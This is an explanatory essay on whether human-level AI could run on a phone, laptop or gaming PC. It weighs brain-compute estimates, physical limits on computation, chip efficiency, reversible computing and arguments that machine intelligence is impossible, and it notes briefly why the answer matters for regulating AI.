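# Could human-level AI run on a personal computer? Physical limits, engineering and regulation

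## The question and the terms it needs

Human-level AI is AI that can do the intellectual work of a capable person. Today's most capable AI systems run on racks of specialized chips in data centers, and people use them over the internet. Personal hardware means a phone, laptop, gaming PC or single workstation that one person can buy and power at home. Researchers disagree about whether human-level AI could run on such a device without relying on a data center.

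The disagreement affects how well governments could control the technology. Inspectors can find a building that draws as much electricity as a town, but they would struggle to find one program among hundreds of millions of home computers. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) gives this as a reason to ask how much hardware human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), needs. Byrnes argues that regulation and monitoring are more likely to prevent dangerous AI if the program needs thousands of high-end chips than if it can run on one gaming PC.

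The first question is whether any known law of physics forbids human-level AI on personal hardware. If none does, the second is what determines whether individuals have it.

People have drawn quick conclusions in both directions. AIwire's *Artificial Super-Intelligence* (2017) quoted Richard Windsor, an analyst at Edison Investment Research, who expected "the laws of physics" to keep the dystopian predictions about AI from coming true. The article's headline cites the end of Moore's law, the trend of transistor counts on a chip doubling about every two years. The end of that trend would limit one way of improving chips, but it wouldn't make a thinking machine physically impossible. The opposite inference is that if no law of physics forbids human-level AI at home, only regulation can prevent it. This overlooks engineering obstacles, among other things.

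### Four conditions

For a person to have human-level AI at home, all of the following must hold:

- Physics allows it. No law of nature rules out the necessary computation within the size, energy supply and heat of a home device.
- Engineers can build it, both the chips and the software, at a price people can pay.
- Someone publishes the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Whoever holds them can run it.
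- The law permits people to obtain the model and the machine, and to use them.

Suppose a company trains a human-level model small enough to run on a gaming PC, but keeps the only copies on its own servers and charges customers per question. Someone who owns a gaming PC has good enough hardware, and no law forbids her from running the model at home, but she still cannot do so because the company has decided not to release it.

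Price can be just as much of an obstacle. Nvidia's RTX 5090, the company's top graphics card for gamers, launched in 2025 at $1,999. The chip on such a card, called a graphics processing unit (GPU), was designed for games but turned out to suit AI. By September 2026 the cheapest American listings for the RTX 5090 had passed $5,000, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's RTX 5090 cards are ending up in AI servers in bulk* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000* gives the same minimum. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found that graphics card prices more broadly had risen 35% in three months. Prices may fall again, so this obstacle, unlike a physical limit, could be temporary.

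The conditions also affect one another. A government can forbid publication of the weights or restrict the machines without doing both. Unpublished weights can still be stolen, and Byrnes expects those of a human-level model to reach the dark web "sooner or later" even if only a few closely watched organizations can train one.

### Three bars for "human-level"

"A capable person" could mean almost anyone, so it helps to define three levels. The lowest is a typical office worker, who writes, schedules, handles records and answers queries at ordinary quality. The middle level is an expert across fields, a system that can do the work of a good specialist in law, medicine, engineering and other fields, as no single human can. The highest is a scientist as capable as John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped to found game theory and modern computing. Byrnes uses this highest level and defines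 it as the ability to invent new science and technology as well as von Neumann could.

The definition should also include speed, because a program that took a month to answer an email would be of little use in an office, however good the answer. Byrnes therefore asks about human-level thought at human speed, and estimates a 75% chance that a high-end gaming PC from January 2023 is enough for it.

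In principle, a lower bar needs no more hardware than a higher one, since a machine with von Neumann's abilities could also do office work, but forecasts for the lower bar can still be higher. When Byrnes wrote, 108 people on the forecasting site Metaculus had given a median estimate of 3 × 10^17 operations per second for human-parity AI, measured five years after its first demonstration. That is about 3,600 times the speed of the gaming card Byrnes had in mind, although the Metaculus question set a much lower bar than von Neumann. Byrnes tentatively suggests that a system of von Neumann's rank probably requires important new ideas, which might also make it efficient, whereas a very large version of existing language models might clear the lower bar by brute force and stay huge. If so, the forecasters were estimating the computing power of the systems engineers will build, while Byrnes was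 estimating that of the systems they could build once they understand the problem better.

People disagree about how far apart the bars are. Richard Ngo, who worked on AI governance, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, argued about it in late 2021. Ngo thought it would be surprising if AI research ability stalled in the narrow gap between an unremarkable person and an Einstein. Yudkowsky had come to believe the gap was somewhat wider than he once thought, because Go programs had taken a couple of years to get from professional to world-beating play. He still found it odd to imagine AIs spending long at a stage where they could run their own corporations but were not much good at science. If the bars are close together, the choice of bar affects when human-level AI could run on a personal computer more than whether it could.

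How hard a task is for humans is a poor guide to how much computing it needs. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher whom Byrnes quotes, pointed out in 2018 that superhuman chess takes a "brain" much smaller than an insect's. Byrnes's rough check supports this, since a superhuman chess program probably has fewer than 50 million weights, while a honeybee has perhaps a billion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Christiano thought that science makes better use of a human brain than chess does, but that nobody knows how much better.

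### Running a model and training one

Training a model creates its weights by adjusting them repeatedly over a very large body of examples. Running the model means using the finished weights to produce answers. A home user only needs to run the model, which takes far less computation than training it.

Computation is measured in FLOPs. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number done per second. The gaming card in Byrnes's estimate, Nvidia's RTX 4090, performs about 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Memory matters as much, because the weights have to fit into it. In November 2026 the programmer Simon Willison wrote about running Qwen 3.8 27B on a laptop. Qwen is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its weights, and "27B" stands for 27 billion weights. At the usual 16 bits per weight, the model fills 54 gigabytes (GB), more than an RTX 5090 can hold.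 Quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, shrinks it to 13.5 GB at 4 bits but loses some accuracy.

The chip must then read those weights to produce each token, which is a word or piece of a word. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read from its memory, is about 1,000 GB per second on the RTX 4090. Reading 13.5 GB for each token therefore limits the card to roughly 74 tokens per second. If arithmetic were the only limit, at about two operations per weight, the card could produce about 1,500. A card answering one person therefore spends most of its time waiting for data from memory, and its advertised FLOP/s figure is a poor guide to how fast it will answer.

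A mixture-of-experts model uses only part of its weights for each token. One with 100 billion weights that uses 10 billion per token can run at about the speed of a 10-billion-weight model, but it needs enough memory to hold all 100 billion.

Training a model takes far more computation than running one. A common rule of thumb is about six operations per weight per token of training text. For 27 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, a plausible amount for a modern model, the total is 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take one RTX 4090 more than 900 years. Lower-precision arithmetic would shorten this, but not enough to make it practical for a hobbyist.

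It is uncertain whether the gap must stay that wide. Byrnes observes that a human brain does about 20 times as much computation in growing from a newborn's into a competent 20-year-old engineer's as it does in one year of that engineer's work. For AI, the analyst Holden Karnofsky had suggested that the ratio might be several hundred million. Byrnes admits having no good explanation for the difference. If future methods came near the human ratio, a gaming PC that could run the resulting AI could also train it, and the owner would no longer depend on anyone else publishing a trained model. Some writers on AI risk go further and think a laptop could in principle do the training.

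Home users can also benefit from other people's training. Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and practitioners generally get better results from training a big model and shrinking it than from training a small one directly. Many of the best small models therefore depend on training done in a data center. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same ability with less computation, helps with both training and running models. The frontier, meaning the most capable models publicly available at a given date, also advances, so a home model can improve every year and still trail it.

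### Four classes of device

The table gives one recent product for each class. At 4 bits per weight, a gigabyte holds two billion weights. The last column is an upper limit because the operating system and the text of the conversation also need memory.

| Device | Example | Memory | Power under load | Most weights at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | iPhone 17 Pro | 12 GB | A few watts | 24 billion |
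| Laptop | MacBook Pro, largest configuration | 128 GB | Up to about 140 watts | 256 billion |
| Gaming PC | RTX 5090 card | 32 GB on the card | 575 watts for the card | 64 billion |
| Home workstation | RTX PRO 6000 card | 96 GB on the card | 600 watts for the card | 192 billion |

The MacBook is a top-end laptop, and an ordinary one has 16 or 32 GB of memory. It can hold larger models than the gaming PC's graphics card because its main processor and graphics processor share one pool of memory, but it reads that memory at about a third of the RTX 5090's speed. A gaming PC can hold more weights in its ordinary memory, but it then runs the model much more slowly. Phones have the tightest limits because they run on a small battery and must shed their heat through a case that someone is holding. At the upper end, an ordinary American wall circuit supplies about 1,800 watts, enough for a workstation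 with two large graphics cards and not much more.

### Kurzweil's $1,000 brain and Yudkowsky's 1995 computer

The idea of a human-level mind in a household computer is older than today's language models. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines* (March 1999) reported a forecast from the inventor Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) that a $1,000 computer would match the processing power of the human brain by 2020 to 2025. The article gave that power as 20 billion calculations per second, evidently a misprint. Kurzweil's own figure, in Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), is 20 million billion, a million times more, with a date of around 2020.

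Measured against that number, the hardware was behind schedule. A thousand dollars in 1999 was worth roughly $1,750 in 2022, when the RTX 4090 went on sale for $1,599. The card falls short of 20 million billion operations per second by a factor of about 240 in standard arithmetic, and by about 20 in the faster, less precise arithmetic that suits AI. It is harder to tell whether the card falls short of a brain, because estimates of the brain's computation differ by orders of magnitude.

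Kurzweil called processing power "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level intelligence, and he did not claim that the $1,000 machine would think. He considered the software more important and expected people to have largely mastered it by 2029, nine years after his forecast date for the machine.

In the 2021 conversation, Ngo asked Yudkowsky how much AI could improve on existing machines through better algorithms, and mentioned an OpenAI measurement of a 44-fold gain over seven years. Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence could probably run a human-equivalent mind on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He "wouldn't be surprised" if human ingenuity eventually levelled off at AGI on a home computer from 1995, but did not know whether getting close would take a hundred years or a thousand. Ngo had in mind about a decade of research on fixed hardware, but Yudkowsky's remark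 is a guess about an eventual limit, not a forecast of what people now living will see.

Byrnes knew of no written argument for either claim and doubted the one about the 286. That chip can address only 16 megabytes of memory, which seemed to him too little to hold the knowledge a human-equivalent mind would need. The same objection applies to a typical home computer of 1995, which had 8 or 16 megabytes. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes, well over a thousand times as much, and Byrnes's case for the gaming PC does not depend on Yudkowsky being right about the older machines.

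## Limits that physics sets on a small computer

Physics limits how little heat a computer can give off, how fast it can run and how much it can store. These limits apply whatever the computer is made of, and today's phones and gaming PCs are far from reaching them. Current methods of building chips impose much tighter limits, which matter more for a home computer over the next few decades.

### Heat and the Landauer limit

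In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing information produces heat. A computer that erases one bit, a single 0 or 1, in surroundings at temperature T must release at least

E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

The limit exists because the basic laws of physics are reversible. Someone who knew the exact state of a closed system could in principle work out every earlier state, so two different pasts can never lead to an identical present. Erasing a memory cell sets it to 0 whether it held a 0 or a 1, so the information about its earlier value must go elsewhere. Frank (2018), in *Back to the Future*, explains that it moves into the surroundings as random motion. This raises their entropy, a measure of disorder, by at least k ln 2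 per bit. Raising entropy by ΔS at temperature T takes heat equal to TΔS, which gives Landauer's formula.

Only operations that lose information have to dissipate this energy. Von Neumann speculated in the 1950s that every logical operation had to, but *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (Lloyd, 2000) explains why he was wrong. The operation NOT loses no information, because it turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so anyone can recover the input from the output. AND gives 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so it loses information when the output is 0, which could have come from any of three pairs of inputs.

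A worked example shows how small the cost is. Suppose a machine performs 10^15 operations per second, which Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, considers more likely than not to be enough to match the brain. The number of bits it erases depends on its circuits. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the most efficient digital multipliers erase about 8n² bits in multiplying two n-bit numbers, which is 128 bits for 4-bit numbers and 8,192 for 32-bit numbers. An allowance of 10,000 bits per operation is therefore generous. The heat is then

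10^15 × 10,000 × 2.9 × 10^-21 joules ≈ 0.03 joules per second, or 0.03 watts.

A phone that can sustain 4 watts has over 100 times this much power, and a 575-watt RTX 5090 graphics card has about 20,000 times as much. Real chips are far less efficient. Nvidia's H100, a data-center GPU from 2022, performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and draws 700 watts.

The minimum energy is proportional to temperature, so a colder computer has a lower limit. *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir, 2026) reports on a superconducting memory bit that runs at -269°C and uses an estimated five times the physical minimum. The minimum at that temperature is about 70 times lower than at room temperature, but even a perfect refrigerator would use enough energy removing the heat to bring the total back up to the room-temperature minimum, and real ones use much more. Amir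 notes that cooling considerably reduces the bit's claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips.

### Speed: the Margolus-Levitin and Bremermann limits

Each step of a computation moves a physical system from one state to another that is distinguishable from it. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* that this takes a quantum system at least a time of h/4E. Here h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10^-34 joule-seconds, and E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level. A computer can therefore perform at most

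4E/h operations per second,

or about 6 × 10^33 for each joule.

*Spacetime foam* (2008) contains a short proof. Let S(t) measure the overlap between the system's state at the start and its state at time t. It begins at 1 and reaches 0 when the two states are fully distinguishable. The real part of S is an average of cos(2πE_n t/h) over the system's energy levels E_n, weighted by their probabilities. For any x of zero or more, cos x is at least 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Applying this to every level gives

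Re S ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) Im S.

When S is 0, its real part (Re S) and imaginary part (Im S) are both 0. The inequality becomes 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, so t must be at least h/4E.

The energy in this formula is the energy present in the working parts, which a machine could in principle reuse again and again, not the power it consumes. By this formula, 10^15 operations per second require only 1.7 × 10^-19 joules, roughly what one electron gains from a one-volt battery. Lloyd points out that dividing the work among more circuits does not raise the total number of operations per second, because each circuit then has less energy and runs more slowly.

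Some very simple systems reach the Margolus-Levitin limit, including single atomic nuclei in early quantum computers. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) identifies all the systems that can. A system always falls short of the limit if it has some random chance of being in each of its possible states, as anything warm does.

Hans Bremermann, a mathematician and biophysicist, had proposed a similar limit in the 1960s. He used Einstein's E = mc² to treat a machine's entire mass as usable energy, and calculated a limit of mc²/h, or about 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second for each kilogram. Critics objected that he had misread the uncertainty relation between energy and time. The Margolus-Levitin theorem avoids that error and, with the same assumption about mass, gives a limit four times as high.

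### Memory and Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found a limit on how much information fits into a given space. A system with total energy E, including the energy of its mass, inside a sphere of radius R can hold at most

2πRE / (ħc ln 2) bits,

where ħ is h/2π and c is the speed of light. For one kilogram in a one-litre sphere this comes to about 1.6 × 10^42 bits. The 128 GB of memory in a top-end laptop holds about 10^12.

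Lloyd calculated what a one-kilogram, one-litre computer, which he called the "ultimate laptop", could do at the limits of physics. If all its mass were available as energy, it could perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. He estimated its memory at 2 × 10^31 bits from the entropy of a litre of radiation with the same energy, a more realistic estimate than Bekenstein's limit. The machine would be a plasma at more than 500 million degrees, which Lloyd compared to a thermonuclear explosion. Correcting its errors could take about 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's output.

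He also considered a kilogram of ordinary matter, which contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each nucleus stored one bit and changed it 10^15 times per second, the machine would perform 10^40 operations per second. But even if it had only 10^23 bits of memory, reading all of it once through a connection carrying 10^12 bits per second would take thousands of years.

Even the figure for ordinary matter is 10^25 times the rate in the worked example, so Lloyd's assumptions could be badly wrong without changing the answer for a home computer. Such a machine would overheat long before it reached the speed limit. If each of the 10^40 operations per second erased one bit, the Landauer heat would be 3 × 10^19 watts, well over a hundred times the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

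### How far conventional chips can go

Nobody knows how to build Lloyd's machine, so the limits of ordinary silicon chips are a better guide to what people could own. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how energy-efficient CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all of today's processors, can become. It adds up the energy needed to switch the transistors and to charge the wires between them.

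They began with the Landauer limit and raised it by one or two orders of magnitude, because a transistor that used so little energy to switch would make too many errors. This gave 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules per switch. They then estimated that one operation on 4-bit numbers switches between 30 and 3,000 transistors. The energy used in the wires depends on their length, the charge each wire holds per volt, and the square of the voltage. They assumed that voltage could fall from about 0.7 volts today to between 0.1 and 0.6 volts. Leakage, the current that flows through idle transistors, was small enough to ignore.

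Random sampling from these ranges gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, or 2.9 × 10^14 on 16-bit numbers, which is about 200 times the efficiency of an H100. Ho and colleagues give a 50% chance that progress stops before that point, and their estimate has a typical error of a factor of five in either direction, so it is not a hard ceiling.

The table shows how many 16-bit operations per second a phone and a gaming card could perform at different efficiencies. The last row is based on 10,000 erased bits per operation.

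| Efficiency | Phone at 4 watts | RTX 5090 card at 575 watts |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 6 × 10^12 | 8 × 10^14 |
| Estimated limit of conventional chips | 1.2 × 10^15 | 1.7 × 10^17 |
| Landauer limit | 1.4 × 10^17 | 2 × 10^19 |

On these figures, a phone with conventional chips at their best could barely reach 10^15 operations per second, and a gaming PC could reach more than a hundred times that. If human-level AI needed 10^18 operations per second at 16-bit precision, both would need a different kind of chip.

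Ho and colleagues report that GPU efficiency has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that rate, a 200-fold gain over the H100 would arrive in the early 2040s. Progress in transistors alone looks slower. Lee (2026), in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room*, reported that IBM's new chip technology is up to 70% more energy-efficient than the one it announced in 2021, and that it could reach the market within five years. Doubling every 2.7 years would have given a factor of 3.6 between 2021 and 2026. GPU designers also gain from better circuits and lower-precision arithmetic, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

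### Moving data and getting rid of heat

The estimate by Ho and colleagues is optimistic in leaving out the energy needed to fetch numbers from separate memory chips, which matters a great deal for AI. It does include the energy used by the short wires inside an arithmetic unit. By their figures for current hardware, a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while sending one bit across the chip takes 0.6 picojoules and reading one bit from main memory takes about 5.

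The Qwen model that Willison wrote about has 27 billion weights. At 4 bits per weight, a chip must read 108 billion bits to produce one token for one user, which takes about 0.54 joules. The arithmetic, at two operations per weight, takes about 0.008 joules, so reading the weights takes more than 60 times as much energy as computing with them. At ten tokens per second, memory access alone would draw 5.4 watts, which is too much for a phone to sustain but easy for a gaming PC to supply.

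A data center can reduce this energy use by reading each weight once and using it for many customers at the same time, which a home machine with one user cannot do. The home user benefits more from models that read fewer weights per token and from hardware that places memory closer to the circuits that do the arithmetic. The 5 picojoules come from present designs and are not a physical limit.

Phones are also limited by having no fan. A phone has a surface of about 0.025 square metres, and still air carries away roughly 10 watts per square metre for each degree the case is warmer than the room. At 43°C, around the temperature at which prolonged contact can burn skin, a phone in a 25°C room sheds about 4.5 watts. It can run at 10 watts for a few minutes while its case warms up, but then it has to slow down. Better chips would do more computation with 4.5 watts, but they wouldn't raise the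 limit. A 15 watt-hour battery would also last only a little over three hours at 4.5 watts.

### Reversible computing

The Landauer limit applies only when a computer erases information, and in principle a computer can avoid nearly all erasure. Landauer saw that a machine could keep its intermediate results instead of deleting them, but he thought this would only postpone the erasure, because the memory would eventually fill up.

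Charles Bennett, a colleague at IBM, found a solution in 1973. The computer performs a calculation and keeps every intermediate result. It copies the answer into blank memory and then runs the calculation backwards, which returns the rest of the memory to its original state without erasing anything. This requires logic gates that work in both directions. A Toffoli gate, for example, has three inputs. It leaves the first two alone and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third starts at 0, it ends as the AND of the other two. Applying the gate again restores the original inputs.

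According to Carlsmith, the extra time and circuitry that reversible programs need are fairly modest. Building the hardware is the difficult part. A normal chip changes a 0 to a 1 by abruptly connecting a wire to the power supply, and the wire's electrical energy ends up as heat. Reversible designs use adiabatic circuits, which raise and lower the voltage gradually and return most of the energy to the supply. Slower changes lose less energy, but the loss would reach zero only if each change took forever. *Design of Reversible Computing Systems; Large Logic, Languages, and Circuits* (2023) calls it a common misunderstanding that these circuits use no energy. It cites energy savings of about a factor of ten in simulations and about a factor of five in measurements, both on older chip technology.

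Frank, who has worked on reversible computing since the 1990s, argues that it is the only way for general-purpose computers to keep becoming more efficient indefinitely. He knows of no physical law that limits these gains. He attributes the slow progress partly to conventional chips, which improved so quickly in the 1990s and 2000s that a new technology would have been out of date before it was ready. Funding was also scarce because some reviewers at science agencies considered the work too practical and companies considered it too radical.

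The hardware has since advanced a little. In August 2025 Vaire Computing, a London company where Frank now works, tested a reversible chip named Ice River. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reported that it used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Frank said it was the first physical chip to combine reversible logic with an on-chip power supply that recycles energy, and that either feature alone saves little. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives a speed of 500 megahertz and an energy-recovery factor of 1.41 for the chip's adding circuit, which is consistent with a saving of about 30%.

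A saving of 30% is tiny next to the 200-fold improvement that may still be possible with conventional chips, and Ice River performed only simple tasks. Vaire's co-founder Hannah Earley told eeNews Europe, in *vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50 of energy*, that the company had deliberately kept the first chip's logic basic and that the second would aim for competitive performance. Aatmesh Shrivastava, a computer engineer at Northeastern University, told Science News that adiabatic computing is slow. Designers can compensate by packing in more circuits, since adiabatic circuits give off less heat, but that makes the chip more expensive. Reversible computing could eventually suit phones, which have little power to spare, but it does not yet affect what anyone can run at home.

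### Arguments that no machine could do it

Some writers argue that no machine of any size can reach human-level intelligence. If they are right, the limits above hardly matter, because even a data center could not run human-level AI.

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose made the best-known argument of this kind in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He started from Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. A program that proves theorems follows such rules, so there is a true statement it cannot prove. Penrose argued that human mathematicians can see that this statement is true, and that their understanding therefore cannot come from running a program. Since the brain is a physical object, he concluded that it must use some physical process that no computer can reproduce.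 He expected to find that process in a future theory combining quantum mechanics with gravity.

Many logicians reject the step about human mathematicians. Gödel's statement is certain to be true only if the rules are consistent, and people cannot be sure that whatever rules govern their own reasoning are. Mathematicians make mistakes and sometimes hold contradictory beliefs. A program that reasoned as they do, errors included, could not be sure that its rules were consistent either.

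David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and pioneer of quantum computing, takes the opposite view. In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in shortened form, he argued that human-level AI must be possible because computation is universal, meaning that a general-purpose computer with the right program can imitate, to any level of detail, everything the laws of physics require an object to do. A brain is a physical object, so some program can do what it does. Deutsch considered it implausible that the brain owes its abilities to unknown physics, and said most researchers in the quantum theory of computation agreed, though he did not give their reasons in the essay.

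Deutsch and Penrose disagree about whether the known laws of physics are enough to explain thinking. Deutsch's argument assumes that they are, so it cannot by itself refute Penrose, who denies it. But no experiment has found a process in the brain that a computer could not imitate, and Penrose's reason for expecting one depends on the disputed step about Gödel's theorem. Even if he were right, engineers might be able to build a machine that used the same process. Deutsch's conclusion holds only if the computer has "enough time and memory", and he gives no figure for either, so it does not establish whether a personal computer would be enough.

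In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith instead argue from mathematics that human-level AI is impossible, like a perpetual motion machine. Rapaport (2023) sets out their reasoning in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*. Landgrebe and Smith hold that engineers could create human-level intelligence only by emulating the human brain in software, which would require a mathematical model that predicts the brain's behaviour. The brain is a complex system, in the sense that its behaviour depends on a long history and that averaging over time or space loses essential information. They claim that no mathematical model can predict such a system well enough, because the model's errors grow exponentially.

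Rapaport, a computer scientist and Smith's colleague at the University at Buffalo, replies that Landgrebe and Smith have shown only that current mathematics cannot do this. A proof of impossibility would have to cover all possible methods. Alan Turing gave such a proof for the halting problem when he showed that no program can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop. Landgrebe and Smith give no comparable proof and rely instead on the opinions of physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg to rule out new mathematics.

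Rapaport also denies that AI has to copy the brain. A program may produce equally good results in a different way, and it doesn't need to be perfect. He sees no reason to demand more of a machine than of people, who deal with a complex world using incomplete knowledge and drive cars without being able to predict everything on the road.

Unpredictability would prevent engineers from making an exact copy of a particular person's brain, but an AI that does office work or engineering doesn't have to be one. This seems to be the decisive objection. Landgrebe and Smith's argument about language has also aged badly. They thought it impossible even to begin collecting enough data to train a neural network that responds appropriately in any conversation. Chatbots trained on large collections of text now converse on almost any subject, and some run on laptops.

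### No known minimum for intelligence

The physical limits are all maximums on how much a computer can calculate and store. Nobody has derived the minimum number of operations and bits a program would need to do a capable person's work, so nobody can yet show that a phone is too small for human-level AI.

The Landauer limit can't be used to work out how many operations a task needs, because the number of bits a task erases is a poor measure of how hard it is. Carlsmith's example is finding the two prime numbers whose product is a given number. Each product has only one such pair, so the answer contains all the information in the question, and in principle a computer need not erase anything to find it. For large numbers, the computer would still have to perform many operations.

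Mathematicians can prove minimum amounts of computation for precisely defined tasks. Any method that sorts a list by comparing two items at a time needs at least 18 million comparisons for some lists of a million items. The proof relies on an exact definition of sorting, and "the intellectual work of a capable person" has no such definition.

Memory is a partial exception. A computer without an outside source of information must store any knowledge that it needs and cannot derive. Byrnes's doubt about the 286 is based on this requirement. His doubt is reasonable but unproven, because nobody knows how far that knowledge can be compressed.

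## The human brain as evidence

A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, runs on about 20 watts, and does the intellectual work of a capable person. Human-level intelligence is therefore physically possible in an object of that size and power. This argument applies to the lowest bar and also to the highest, because von Neumann's abilities came from a human brain. It doesn't strictly apply to the middle bar, expertise in every field, because no person has ever had that.

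The brain uses about 20 watts, less than laptops and gaming PCs draw under load. A phone can sustain only about 4 watts, so the brain does not prove that a phone-sized device could match it.

The existence argument also leaves open whether engineers can match the brain with silicon chips and the algorithms they know. A brain grows from living cells, and its synapses both store information and compute with it, whereas a home computer keeps most of its data in separate memory chips. Penrose, who thinks no computer could do what a brain does, could still accept the argument. Applying it to a gaming PC requires an estimate of how much computing the brain does.

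### Carlsmith's four methods

The best-known estimate is the one that Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, made for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. He wanted to know how many FLOP/s would be enough for any cognitive task a brain can perform, given the right software. His summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), compares this to planning a bridge by counting the bricks in an old one. That many bricks would be enough, but a better design might need fewer.

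Carlsmith gives the most weight to the mechanistic method, which adds up the work of the brain's cells. About 10^11 neurons send each other electrical pulses, called spikes, through 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. If each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times per second, between 10^13 and 10^15 spikes cross synapses every second. Simulating a spike's effect on the receiving neuron takes about one operation in a simple model. He allows up to 100 in case the process is more complicated, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Calculating when each neuron fires adds 100 to a million FLOP/s per neuron, which is also 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

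Carlsmith leaves out most of the chemistry inside each cell because, he argues, a process there can affect a person's thinking only if it changes the signals the cell sends to others. He expects learning to fit within the same range, partly because many of the changes involved are slow. The brain's other kinds of signalling are slower, less precise or rarer than spikes, or less clearly relevant. Some evidence suggests a much higher requirement. One group trained a neural network to reproduce the behaviour of a single neuron in detail, and a model of the whole brain built that way could need 10^21 FLOP/s.

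The functional method starts from a part of the brain whose work computers can already approximate. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina's detection of edges and motion takes 10^9 calculations per second. The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times larger, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use, which gives 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second. But the retina does more than detect edges and motion. Estimates based on newer neural networks that predict the retina's output range from 10^16 to 10^20 for the whole brain, though Carlsmith is very unsure of those figures.

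Carlsmith also estimated the brain's computation from the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes. The image classifier EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10^9 FLOP per picture, or 10^10 FLOP/s at ten pictures per second, which is roughly the human rate. He guessed that people use 1% of their visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain, for this task, and that fully matching them would take 100 times the classifier's computation. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Other guesses gave results from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, and he describes the inputs as "very made-up".

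For the limit method, Carlsmith divided the brain's 20 watts by the Landauer energy. The result is about 7 × 10^21 operations per second if each erases one bit, and about 10^19 with today's designs for multiplying circuits. These figures are not a strict ceiling, because computation can in principle avoid erasing bits. Still, in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), the physicist expects such figures to be substantial overestimates, because a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its output fibre.

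The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information. Christiano thought the brain did no better at this than Nvidia's V100, an older data-center GPU, which would suggest 10^14 FLOP/s or less. The research group AI Impacts compared the brain with supercomputers by how fast they trace connections through a network, and got 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not vet either estimate.

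Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain's performance, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. These are personal judgements. Neuroscientists have no consensus on the question, and Carlsmith warns that the experts he found may have leaned towards low numbers. An RTX 4090 performs about a twelfth of 10^15 FLOP/s in standard arithmetic and gets close to it only in its least precise modes.

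The estimate also depends on the large assumption that the computer has enough memory and can read it fast enough. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store every synapse in his brain simulation, so his program had to regenerate the wiring at each step.

### Byrnes's case for one gaming card

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes takes Carlsmith's mechanistic method and lowers the numbers:

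1. The brain has about 10^14 synapses. Byrnes traces the higher figure of 10^15 to generous rounding and to a calculation that gave every neuron as many synapses as the large cells of the cortex, the brain's outer layer.
2. Neurons fire 0.1 to 1 times per second, probably closer to 0.1, so 10^13 to 10^14 spikes cross synapses each second.
3. Each of these takes one operation or less. In one model that he finds plausible, a neuron combines its inputs mostly with simple logic such as AND and OR.
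4. An AI therefore needs at most 10^14 FLOP/s, about what an RTX 4090 can do.

Byrnes considers this bound very conservative because an AI would not have to imitate neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers vastly faster than it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator multiplying them. He guesses that running the brain's learning algorithm directly would reduce the computation needed by a factor of perhaps 100, but acknowledges that he gives no justification for the number. In December 2025 he added the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 game console that ran at about 3 megahertz. PCs running at 25 megahertz could imitate it well enough to play its games, but a near-perfect imitation strained a 3-gigahertz PC in 2011.

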